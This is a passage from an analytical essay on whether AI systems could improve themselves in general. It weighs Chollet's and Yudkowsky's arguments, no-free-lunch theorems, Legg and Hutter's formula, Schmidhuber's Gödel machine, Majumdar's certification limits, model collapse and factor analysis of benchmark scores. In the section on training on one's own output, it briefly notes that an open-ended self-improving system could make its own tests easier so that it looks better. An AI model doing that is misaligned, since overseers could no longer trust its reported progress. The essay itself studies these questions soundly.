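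Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with someone guessing the next result in a long series of heads and tails. One guesser assumes that heads comes up 73% of the time and never changes that assumption. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. That is 1/2 before any results, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A person can also notice a repeating pattern, such as strict alternation. The table, adapted from his example, gives the long-run share of correct guesses when each guesser always picks the likelier side.

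| Guesser | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Strict alternation | Sequence rigged against the guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 73% heads | 73% | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Uses Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 50% at best | 0% |
| Uses Laplace's rule and spots patterns | 73% | 93% | Nearly 100% | 0% |

Each guesser in the table does well in more environments than the one above it. The pattern-spotter's wider range comes with a few mistakes at the start, because it has to learn what the 73% guesser assumed and may be misled by a chance pattern. After that, it does at least as well as the others in every environment.

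None of the three has universal ability. For any fixed method of guessing, there is a sequence on which every guess is wrong. A cleverer method couldn't succeed on every sequence either, because two sequences can match for a thousand flips and then differ, and no single guess is right for both. Universal ability is therefore conceptually impossible. But a system that rewrote itself from the first guesser into the third would have improved its general ability, which involves no contradiction. The real world is also full of patterns. After a million heads in a row, another head is more likely than a tail. Chollet's appeal to the theorems counts against universal ability, which general self-improvement doesn't require.

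The same confusion arose in a public dispute in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that humans only imagine themselves to be general. He gave the example of chess, which he thinks people are terrible at because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

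Hassabis drew the right distinction but defended it partly with a weak argument. He said that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, but it can't read an X-ray without a suitable program. Kevin Kelly's *Wired* essay *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) had already objected to arguments of this form, on the grounds that all computation is equivalent only if one ignores time and memory, and that in practice an answer may take too long to be useful. The invention of the 747 is much better evidence, because people did it within the time and memory they had.

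LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that humans have neither kind of ability. They write that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of the possible functions, and seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

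A system of limited size can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, as a small case shows. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules that answer yes or no to each string. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ computer programs of up to 900 binary digits, so together they can carry out fewer than one in 2¹²³ of the rules. Nearly all the other rules amount to random lists of answers, with no pattern that anyone could learn or would want to. The count is therefore evidence against universal ability, but it doesn't show how many of the problems that matter to people these programs can solve.

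At a summit in India in February 2026, LeCun said humans are terrible at route planning, chess and solving equations, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. People know about these weaknesses and have built machines to make up for them, but there may be blind spots that nobody has noticed. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can perform, so a test written by people could hardly reveal an ability that all people lack. This is a good reason not to treat human ability as the limit of what is possible, but it doesn't make people narrow. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports the common objection that humans can be generalists without being the best at every task or outperforming a calculator. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen, for example,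 can learn to drive even though he loses to a chess program.

### Specialists that learn quickly

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that the best systems will be specialists. If a system has a fixed amount of energy, taking on more tasks leaves less for each. Training one network on several tasks can help if the tasks share some structure, but it can also make the network worse if they require conflicting changes to its weights. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built it for that purpose. They don't expect one system to match the best specialists at both predicting protein shapes and folding laundry, unless it contains specialised parts. Kelly made a similar claim in 2017, when he compared a general mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs passably and none very well.

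This may be true, but a lot of general self-improvement would still be possible. Sharpening every blade of a Swiss Army knife can make it better at all its jobs, even if a chef's knife is still better in the kitchen. To improve in general, a system has to exceed its own earlier performance on many tasks, but it doesn't have to beat every specialist.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative that is also rather general. They call it Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. If one copy of such a system learned to fold proteins and another learned to fold laundry, each would be a specialist, but both would have the same ability to learn quickly. A system that raised its own speed of learning would therefore improve on many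 different tasks, including tasks nobody had thought of yet. That is general self-improvement by the definition used here, whether or not the resulting system is called "general".

Their measure is close to one that Chollet (2019) worked out in detail in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how difficult the new tasks are. Skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers with unlimited training data can produce any level of skill on a given task. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for other tasks, but a chess program need not have any such abilities.

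For a self-improving system, the difference between gaining skills and getting better at learning new ones matters a good deal. Suppose a system writes practice problems for itself in a hundred subjects and trains on all of them. Its scores may rise in every one while it still learns a new subject as slowly as before, and a sceptic could fairly call the result a hundred narrow improvements. If it can now master a new subject with half the practice it would once have needed, it has improved at something that applies across subjects. Chollet designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles, to test this sort of ability in a way that allows comparison with humans. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said in 2026 that the models' reasoning keeps getting more general but that they still lack the ability to learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity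 in the foothills of the singularity*.

Any measurement of this kind needs a list of tasks. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) objects that a suite of tests for generality defines one particular task, scoring well on that suite. A good score may go together with good performance elsewhere, but it doesn't guarantee it. This seems right, so no finite set of tests can prove that a system is general. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing on tasks they chose after the system had finished improving itself. If those scores repeatedly rise too, the remaining doubt is the same as for any generalisation from evidence.

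### Brains, tools and other people

Chollet's second argument was that if the brain determined how much a person could achieve, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world, but he wrote that most do not. In the interview, he said that Einstein's genius might have gone unnoticed in the patent office if Einstein had not come across a great problem at the right time. He thinks that even today the environment holds very clever people back more than their brains do.

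Yudkowsky replied that Einstein did not have a brain a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. He compared humans to cars of the same model with slightly different ornaments, so we can learn little from their differences about what other designs could do. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this that no human could reach the Moon.

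Chollet could answer that humans surpass chimpanzees because of their culture. He wrote that a clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". However, no chimpanzee has ever learned physics from human teaching. When the surroundings are the same and the results differ this much, the brain must account for a large part of the difference. This defeats Chollet's inference from human geniuses, but not his milder point that ability achieves little without a problem to work on and the means to tackle it.

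He also argued that no individual human could build an AI system alone, because it takes a civilisation with its books, computers and mathematics, and that a single AI will be no more able than a single person to build something greater than itself. Yudkowsky thought this relied on the false premise that no single agent can get far ahead of what human civilisation achieves on a problem. Chess and Go are counterexamples. In Go, the program AlphaGo Zero passed the best human players, who had centuries of human play to learn from, after three days of playing against itself. In chess, Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, so adding more minds doesn't always help much.

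Go is an unusually favourable case for self-improvement because its rules fit on a page, a program can play millions of games on a computer, and each game ends with a clear winner. Reading contracts or choosing which experiment to run has none of these advantages. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between learning Go and learning to reason well, though he allowed that someone might still find one. Chen and colleagues found that the strongest results in self-improvement come where a formal checker can verify the answer, and Go results are about as easy to check as any. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a counterexample to the claim that no single system can outdo a civilisation at anything, but it is weak evidence that one could do so at most of the things civilisations do.

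Another weakness in Chollet's comparison is the word "single". A company can run thousands of copies of an AI system, each with access to the same papers and software that human researchers use. Yudkowsky remarked that it makes little practical difference whether one imagines a hundred agents or one, provided they act coherently. If intelligence is spread across tools and colleagues, as Chollet says, an AI system can have both.

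### Steady progress from growing effort

The best-supported part of Chollet's case concerns growth. Manufacturing robots help make better manufacturing robots, and investors with more money can make more money. Science helps produce computers and the internet, which in turn speed up science. These systems improve themselves without growing explosively, and Chollet argues that this is because as soon as one part improves, another part holds the system back. He compares this to a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates. In a vacuum it might keep speeding up, but in air it would soon reach a top speed.

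In the interview, Chollet cited work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries over the past century or more. If scientific output were growing exponentially, the total significance of each decade's discoveries should rise steeply. Chollet reports that it has stayed roughly flat in physics, biology and medicine. The number of scientists and the computing power available to them have grown exponentially over the same period. Kelly described the same pattern in AI in 2017, writing that only the inputs were growing exponentially. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, an enthusiast for the singularity, told Kelly that each further level of ability would take exponentially more computation.

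Yudkowsky replied that world economic output refutes Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems grow linearly or level off, and it plainly does. Economies have grown exponentially over long periods despite all sorts of bottlenecks, because people look for ways around them. Yudkowsky largely agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies and the fact that every new scientist has to start learning from scratch, and he expected neither to apply to a unified AI system. He offered little evidence for this conjecture.

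Even if the ratings are accurate, we can't tell from them what an AI system would do. Suppose that every doubling of research effort yields one more unit of progress. If effort doubles every twenty years, progress is linear, which matches Chollet's description, but it stays linear only as long as the doubling time stays constant. If every unit of progress instead shortens the next doubling time by a quarter, the first unit takes 20 years, the second 15, the third about 11 and so on, and any number of units would arrive within 80 years. That would be an intelligence explosion, or at least an explosion in research, even though ideas get harder to find at exactly the rate Chollet describes.

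It therefore matters how much progress in a field speeds the growth of the effort devoted to it. In human science this effect is weak. A better microscope helps a biologist but doesn't train another one, which still takes about twenty-five years. Chollet himself suggested that spending on science adjusts to keep progress linear because the scientific community expects linear progress. If so, the linear trend is due to that expectation as much as to any law of discovery. With AI, the researchers may be programs that a company can copy, although the company still has to find computers to run them.

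Yudkowsky also objected to arguments that treat any limit as reassuring. Chollet's device has a top speed, but we can't tell from the example whether that speed is close to the present one or a thousand times higher. Kelly believed that humans might already be at or near the maximum of intelligence, and asked what evidence there was that they were not. But he admitted that he could be wrong about all of his claims, and that the chance of a singularity was greater than zero.

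### The human case

Humanity is the best candidate for something that has already improved itself in general. The earliest writing mostly recorded goods such as grain and beer, but people later used it for laws, poems and proofs, which the bookkeepers were not trying to improve. Schools spread reading and arithmetic to millions of people, and science gave them ways to check their beliefs about subjects as different as disease and the composition of stars. Earlier generations' work made it possible for people today to read X-rays and interpret contracts, which our ancestors on the savannah never had to do.

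Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technological artifacts. Intelligence in their sense has not changed much, so biology explains little of the gains in human problem-solving, which must have come mainly from techne.

Writing helped with more than keeping track of grain, so it is a counterexample to the strongest form of the heterogeneity objection, which holds that problems are too unlike one another for any improvement to carry over. The gains were also recursive, because writing made teaching easier, and educated people invented better instruments and ways of teaching.

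The usual reply is that a whole society achieved this. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made it in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* says the essay critically examines the fear that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. De Vries's *Until Its Time Comes*, a response that agrees with most of the essay, says Chiang's central claim is that recursive self-improvement happens in civilisation as a whole and not in individuals. Chollet had said much the same. He wrote that a gifted person born ten thousand years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never have learned to read. Talent could not have let that person skip the intervening centuries.

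The reply is historically accurate, so the human case doesn't show that a lone program could rewrite itself into something generally better. But a line of models and the company that builds it look much more like a small society than like an isolated mind. Chiang's claim gives no reason to think that such a group couldn't improve in general, since human society, a group of the same broad type, already has.

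Society can both read X-rays and interpret contracts partly because it trains radiologists and lawyers separately. Pinker could therefore describe society as a large collection of gadgets, each improved by its own specialists. This is partly true, but radiologists and lawyers all went to school and depend on the printed word, so improvements in schooling or printing would help both professions.

The slowness of human progress is harder to interpret. Modern science came about five thousand years after the first written accounts, but much of that time went to things a machine might avoid. People die and their children have to learn to read from scratch, whereas a company can copy a trained model in minutes. A model can also learn from much of what humanity has written without repeating the work that produced it. Other delays came from the need to observe the world, which Pinker stresses, and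 copying a model doesn't shorten those.

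## What the theorems prove

Chollet appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems because they seem to prove the heterogeneity objection mathematically. If every problem-solving method does equally well on average, no system can raise its average, and every gain on some problems comes with a loss on others. The theorems are correct, but they count against universal ability, which general self-improvement doesn't require.

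### Three places to look

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the version that covers search. They consider an algorithm that looks at one place after another, finds a value at each, and uses the values it has found to choose where to look next. A problem is an assignment of a value to every place. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any number of looks m, they prove that

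Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over every possible problem f, and d is the list of values found after m looks. Taken over all possible problems, the two algorithms therefore come across any given list of values equally often, and any score that depends only on those values has the same average for both. An algorithm that always climbs, for example, is on average no better at finding the highest point than one that always descends. The theorem counts only looks at new places, so it ignores thinking time.

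Suppose the task is to find a 1 among three places, each of which holds 0 or 1. There are 2³ = 8 possible worlds. One searcher looks at the places in the order 1, 2, 3, and another in the order 3, 1, 2. If a world contains no 1, both need three looks to find that out.

| World (places 1, 2, 3) | Looks needed, order 1-2-3 | Looks needed, order 3-1-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 1 0 | 2 | 3 |
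| 1 0 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 0 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Every other search order also averages 1.75. Whatever values a searcher has seen, any unopened place holds a 1 in half of the worlds still possible, so those values don't help it choose where to look next.

If the third place always holds a 1, only the last four worlds remain. The searcher that starts there needs one look, while the searcher that goes there last still averages 1.75. In the first four worlds, where the third place holds a 0, the searcher that starts there averages 2.5 looks and the one that goes there last averages 1.75. The gain and the loss cancel only if both halves of the table count equally. Wolpert and Macready make the same point when they write that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it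 meets.

Self-modification doesn't change the average. Suppose a program looks at place 1 and, if it finds a 0 there, rewrites its own code to look at place 3 next. It therefore searches in the order 1, 3, 2, which also averages 1.75. Wolpert and Macready define an algorithm as a rule that takes a record of past looks and returns a new place. A program that rewrites itself a thousand times still returns some new place for each record, so its behavior still follows one such rule. Rewriting could help only if the program also got information from somewhere else, such as a hint about which worlds are likely.

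The same reasoning applies to people. A child looking for a toy also uses what she has seen to decide where to look next. Averaged over all possible worlds, she does no better than a child who searches at random, and growing up would not help her. Yet people do get better at finding things, and at much else, so if the theorem ruled out general improvement in machines, it would wrongly rule out human learning too. The weak point in the argument is the assumption that all worlds are equally likely.

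This assumption also has odd consequences for how systems improve themselves in practice. A system may produce several versions of itself, test each on held-back problems, and keep the best. Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos*, a trade publication's summary of a later paper by Wolpert, explains that keeping the worst works equally well under the theorems unless one makes a further assumption. This sounds absurd because nearly everyone assumes that a version that did well on past problems will tend to do well on new ones.

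### Why one learner can handle many subjects

The assumption still needs evidence. Strauss and Balasubramanian write in *No Free Lunch* that many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how they got around the theorem. That demand is fair, and believers in general self-improvement can meet it only by showing that different real-world problems share some structure.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure structure in data by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A very short program can print a million alternating heads and tails, but for a typical run of a million fair coin flips, no program is much shorter than the run itself. Patternless data like this are by far the most common kind, since at most one string in 512 has a program at least ten binary digits shorter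 than itself. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over data with no pattern to learn. Goldblum and colleagues prove that if a dataset's labels are random and the dataset is large enough, no classifier of limited size can do noticeably better than guessing.

Ordinary datasets are different. The researchers trained neural networks on images and tables of facts, then used the networks to compress the correct labels. On most of the datasets, this took far fewer digits than random labels would need. They also took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, arranged the entries like the pixels of a picture, and gave them to networks designed for recognising images. The networks still learned to predict the right answers, although the tables contain no spatial pattern.

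Their explanation is that neural networks prefer simple rules, and that simple rules work in many subjects. A standard result in learning theory makes this precise. Suppose a learner finds a rule that takes K binary digits to write down, using n examples. With probability 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error on the n examples + √((0.69K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If a rule takes 1,000 binary digits to write down and was learned from 100,000 examples, then with 95% confidence it does at most about six percentage points worse on new examples than on those it was learned from. This limit is the same whether the examples concern aeroplanes or tumours. The new examples must come from the same source as the old ones, so the result doesn't guarantee that a rule learned from aeroplanes will help with tumours.

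Goldblum and colleagues found evidence of a general learning method, which is different from transfer. Their image networks still had to learn about airline delays from airline data, but a better learning method would help in every subject. The researchers also found that software can pick the right model for a particular problem, a choice human experts often make. It can test many candidates on held-back data and choose the best, with little risk of picking one that scored well only by chance.

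A sceptic could object that people collected these datasets because they expected to find patterns in them. The datasets are not a random sample of the world's problems, which limits how far the result extends, but for most purposes the problems people care about are the ones that matter. Wolpert and Macready also warned against generalising from an algorithm's results on a few sample problems.

### A formula for general intelligence

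Pinker has remarked that no logician has outlined general intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published such an outline in 2007 under the title *Universal Intelligence*. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so an environment with a ten-digit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-digit description has a weight of about one in a million.

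The formula covers all computable environments, but it avoids the no-free-lunch theorem by giving them unequal weights. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) illustrates how steep this kind of weighting is. It lists 177,591 rules that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Each of the simplest rules, which repeat one digit for ever, has about 117,000 times the weight of one of the most complicated rules.

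Nobody can calculate an agent's score, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. But a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Legg and Hutter's formula is precise and consistent, so it answers the objection that general intelligence is a meaningless idea. It is less useful for measuring *general* self-improvement, because a system could raise its score a great deal by improving in one very simple environment, just as System A raised its average over the five tasks by improving only at training code.

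*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which Hutter and Jan Leike published in 2015, exposed a more serious weakness. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in their terms, on the reference machine that runs the program. Suppose one agent gets full reward in environment X and none in Y, and another agent does the reverse. If X takes 5 digits to describe and Y takes 10, the first agent scores 1/32 and the second 1/1,024. In a language that describes Y in 5 digits and X in 10, the second agent scores 32 times as high as the first. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, however unintelligent, there is a reference machine that puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum.

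Theorists usually treat the choice of language as harmless because switching languages changes every program's length by at most a fixed number of binary digits. Zenil and colleagues note that this constant can matter a lot for short objects. It matters even more here because it appears in an exponent, so a constant of only 20 binary digits can change a weight by a factor of a million.

An agent that does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in at least one, scores higher on any reference machine, just as System B improved however its five tasks were weighted. But no agent beats another this way across all computable environments, because someone could always write an environment that rewards the old behaviour and punishes the new one. Any claim of general improvement therefore has to refer to a narrower set of environments.

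Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds this into a definition. He concludes that a claim about general intelligence is undefined unless it specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time and computing power. The system must then satisfy nine conditions, including succeeding on most of the tasks, learning a new one within a limited number of attempts, and doing better on new tasks after practising on others. Requiring all four details seems too strict for everyday speech, but it is reasonable advice for anyone who claims that a system has improved in general.

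### The Gödel machine

Legg and Hutter's formula defines ability, but it has no step in which a system improves itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on self-improving programs since the 1980s, supplied one in 2003 with a design that he called the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works like this:

1. The machine starts with a program that has two parts. One part does the machine's ordinary work, and the other searches for mathematical proofs.
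2. The program contains axioms, which are statements that the machine takes as given. They describe its own code, its hardware, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function, which is the quantity it should maximise.
3. The proof searcher looks for a theorem of one particular form. The theorem must establish that a specific rewrite of the machine's code, made now, will bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
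4. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite at once. It may replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher.
5. The new program carries on from there with whatever proof searcher it now has.

In step 3's comparison, the option of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so a machine that proves the theorem has also proved that waiting isn't worthwhile. The design also doesn't need one program to improve the improver, another to improve that one, and so on. Zhang and colleagues remark that a single proof covers all these levels.

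A machine can contain a complete description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how in the 1940s while working on machines that reproduce. His machine has a working part and a tape that describes it. The machine uses the tape twice, first as instructions for building a copy of the working part and then as something to copy onto the new machine. Zhang and colleagues connect this with a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which guarantees that a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it. Von Neumann also thought that machines below some critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones, but he never managed to define that level.

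Suppose the machine's utility function counts only how much good training code it writes in an hour. The axioms describe a routine that adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, which the machine uses constantly. The machine proves that n(n + 1)/2 always gives the same total in fewer steps, and that the change will save more time than it takes to make, so it rewrites the routine. If the part of the program that reads X-rays uses the same routine, the machine now also reads more X-rays in an hour, although its utility function doesn't count them. If the proof searcher uses the routine too, the machine will also find its next improvement sooner.

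This is general and recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, and nothing in the description is contradictory. Schmidhuber's design therefore gives a strong reason to think that general self-improvement is conceptually possible. It doesn't imply that a real machine would improve itself much. Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available to it, given its axioms, but he did not prove that the machine will ever make one.

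Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A machine that makes only the changes it can prove are improvements may therefore have to ignore some real improvements. Zhang and colleagues prove that no program can decide for every possible change whether it is an improvement. Neither result prevents the machine from finding the improvements it can prove, and there may be plenty of those.

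Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Pinker's arithmetic about blind search applies to a machine that has to start by trying proofs one after another, though it didn't apply to Aaronson's fast Einstein. A machine that checks a billion candidates a second needs about 80 trillion years to try every string of up to 100 binary digits, and useful proofs about real software are much longer. A better proof searcher would save most of this time, but the machine has to find its first useful proof with its original one.

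The axioms also limit what the machine can prove. They can describe its own code exactly, so a proof about adding numbers is feasible. But to prove that a rewrite will make it more accurate at reading X-rays, the machine would need axioms about how tumours look, and nobody can write those down with certainty. The design is therefore best suited to making software faster. Zhang and colleagues report that the programs named after the Gödel machine that people have run use tests instead of proofs.

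### Can a system certify its own generality?

Majumdar proves that no program can correctly decide, from the description of every agent, whether that agent is generally intelligent, even when the tasks, scoring and budget are fixed. It follows that an agent can't reliably certify its own generality, or that of a successor it designs. Majumdar concludes that plans for recursive self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they depend on such a certificate.

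The proof relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which covers properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can always determine whether a given program has it. For example, a program could carry out some calculation and then behave exactly like an agent that everyone accepts as general. This program is general if the calculation ends, but otherwise it never acts and so is not general. A method that could always determine whether a program is general could therefore also determine whether any given calculation ends, and Turing proved that no program can do that.

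This argument needs programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have a budget. A certifier could run the program until the budget runs out. If the long calculation hasn't finished by then, the agent has failed the task. With a finite list of tasks, the certifier could check them all, though it might take an impractically long time. With infinitely many tasks, it could test enough of them to estimate the agent's success rate as precisely as needed, and would be uncertain only about agents whose rate is close to the pass mark. Majumdar's theorem seems to hold for agents without a time limit, but the step to agents with one is doubtful.

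He could reply that the certifier also has limited resources, so it can't try everything. That is true and matters in practice, but it isn't about what computers can decide in principle.

Even where the theorem holds, it rules out only a certifier that is right about every agent. A system could still recognise many good successors and reject many bad ones. It could also do without certificates, and Majumdar accepts that an agent may improve its measured performance on the tasks it observes. Suppose someone outside the system tests the old version on 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the list, and the new version on another 1,000. If the old version succeeds on 850 and the new version on 900, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the test requires no proof about the code.

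Two of Majumdar's other results are also less discouraging than he suggests. He states that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make an agent lose its generality. His proof replaces some of the tasks with ones on which the agent fails. If the definition allows an agent to fail on 10% of tasks, the proof has to replace more than 10% of them to be sure of disqualifying it, which isn't a small change. A large enough change would certainly disqualify a general system, just as a doctor would stop being competent if made to work as an electrician.

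He also limits the expected difference between an agent's average score on the n tasks it practised on and its average on new tasks from the same source. With scores between 0 and 1, this difference is at most √(2I/n), where I is the amount of information the agent has absorbed from the practice tasks. If I is 50 and n is 10,000, the limit is 0.1, and it shrinks as I gets smaller. A system that improves its practice scores without memorising much about the individual tasks is therefore likely to do better on new tasks too. The formula supports this rather than Majumdar's conclusion that an agent that absorbs little can't provide good evidence of transfer.

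### Training on one's own output

Zenil and colleagues consider what happens when a system has no outside signal at all. Suppose a model generates text and its successor learns only to imitate that text. If Q is the distribution of the old model's output and R is the distribution of the new one's, the new model's average training loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term measures how varied the old model's output is, and the new model can't change it. The second measures how much R differs from Q, and is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. If the old model answers a medical question correctly 70% of the time, so does an exact copy, and so does every copy of that copy.

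Imperfect copying can make AI systems worse over generations. In a simple version of this process, where each generation learns only from N samples of the one before, each generation loses on average 1/N of the remaining variety. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the variety is left after 100 generations. Researchers call this kind of decay model collapse. Zenil and colleagues point out that the formula describes plain resampling, not neural network training in general, and that some studies have avoided the decay by keeping old data.

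There is some evidence of the same effect in language models that revise their own work. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation across nine models and seven language pairs. Revision improved the style and fluency of the translations but made them only slightly and inconsistently more faithful to the original. It moved the text towards the model's usual way of writing and left many of the draft's mistakes in place.

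The data-processing inequality, from information theory, sets a more general limit. However a system processes its observations and background knowledge, its output can't contain more information about an unknown fact than they already contained. For example, a model that has no evidence about a new disease can't learn about the disease from its own output.

But a system can get much better without gaining information about the world. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a row of positions, one of which is marked. Suppose there are 1,024. The row determines which position is marked, which is 10 bits of information, but a system that has checked only half the positions has 5.5 bits on average. By checking the rest, it gets all 10 bits without any new data. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which moves are best, so a program that knows the rules can go on improving for a long time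 just by calculating.

Zenil and colleagues' proof supports a much weaker conclusion than their paper's title, which says that self-improvement is "not near" unless systems learn to build and test explicit models of how things work. The proof covers only systems that learn by imitating their own output, and they call it "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". If something other than the model decides which outputs are good, the model's successor need not be a copy of it. AlphaGo Zero generated all its own games, but the rules of Go determined who won. Similarly, a program that rewrites code can measure how fast the new code runs, and a program that writes proofs can send them to a proof checker.

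The outside signal may also become very small. In one model, each generation learns from a mixture of real data and its predecessor's output. If the share of real data is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, only 1% of the original error is left after 99 rounds, even though real data make up only 1% of the mixture in the last round. If the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The total correction over time matters more than the amount in any single round.

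They also compared three kinds of loop in a small experiment. A program saw the first eight digits of a binary sequence and had to find the hidden rule that had generated it. The researchers did this for 48 rules, with 14 rounds of learning for each:

| Where each new digit came from | Accuracy on later digits | Found the exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own current guess | 53.8% | 2.1% |
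| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true sequence, where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give about 50%. In all three loops, the program's chosen rule agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so the program could not tell from its own consistency that it was wrong. The program that chose its own questions also found the rule faster, in about five rounds on average compared with seven for random checks. This hints at how the process could become recursive, because a better system may ask better questions. But this was a toy experiment, in which the list of candidate rules always contained the right one and the outside answers were always true.

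The difficulty for general self-improvement is finding outside signals for tasks that, unlike Go, have no clear winner. A second model could judge the first one's work, but it may share the first one's mistakes. Zenil and colleagues found that models from the same family tended to depart from a set of simple rules in more similar ways than models from different families did. They chose this test after seeing other results and call the finding exploratory.

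As a system takes on new kinds of task, its judges may also have to improve. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, where the standard of success stays fixed, from open-ended self-improvement, where a system also changes the standard by which it judges itself. An open-ended system could come to look better by making its own tests easier. Zenil and colleagues think it can avoid this only if its new tests are still checked against something it doesn't control, such as an experiment, and they expect that maintaining this check may be harder than thinking of possible improvements.

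## Whether AI abilities rise together across tasks

The theorems don't determine how much the tasks that people care about have in common, but benchmark scores give some evidence. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, the tests probably depend on something in common, and a system that improved in that respect might do better on all of them at once. Researchers have looked for this pattern in hundreds of AI models, using the method that psychologists developed to measure g in people.

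### From a table of scores to one factor

The results of any set of tests fit into a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, which the Stanford AIMS Lab calls a response matrix. This one is imaginary:

| Model | Coding | Law | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| 4 | 60 | 65 | 40 |
| 5 | 70 | 70 | 60 |

A statistician extracts the general factor as follows:

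1. Replace each score with its distance from the column's average, measured in units of that column's spread. This stops a test with widely scattered scores from counting for more than the others.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. Coding has a correlation of 0.9 with both law and X-rays, and law has a correlation of 0.7 with X-rays.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from one model to the next. Here the weights are 0.61 for coding and 0.56 for each of the others. Statisticians call this sum the largest principal component.

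The largest component accounts for 89% of the variation in the table. If the three tests were unrelated, it would account for about a third. The next component, which accounts for 10%, is the difference between a model's results in law and X-rays. Models 2 and 4 do relatively better in law, and Model 3 does relatively better on X-rays.

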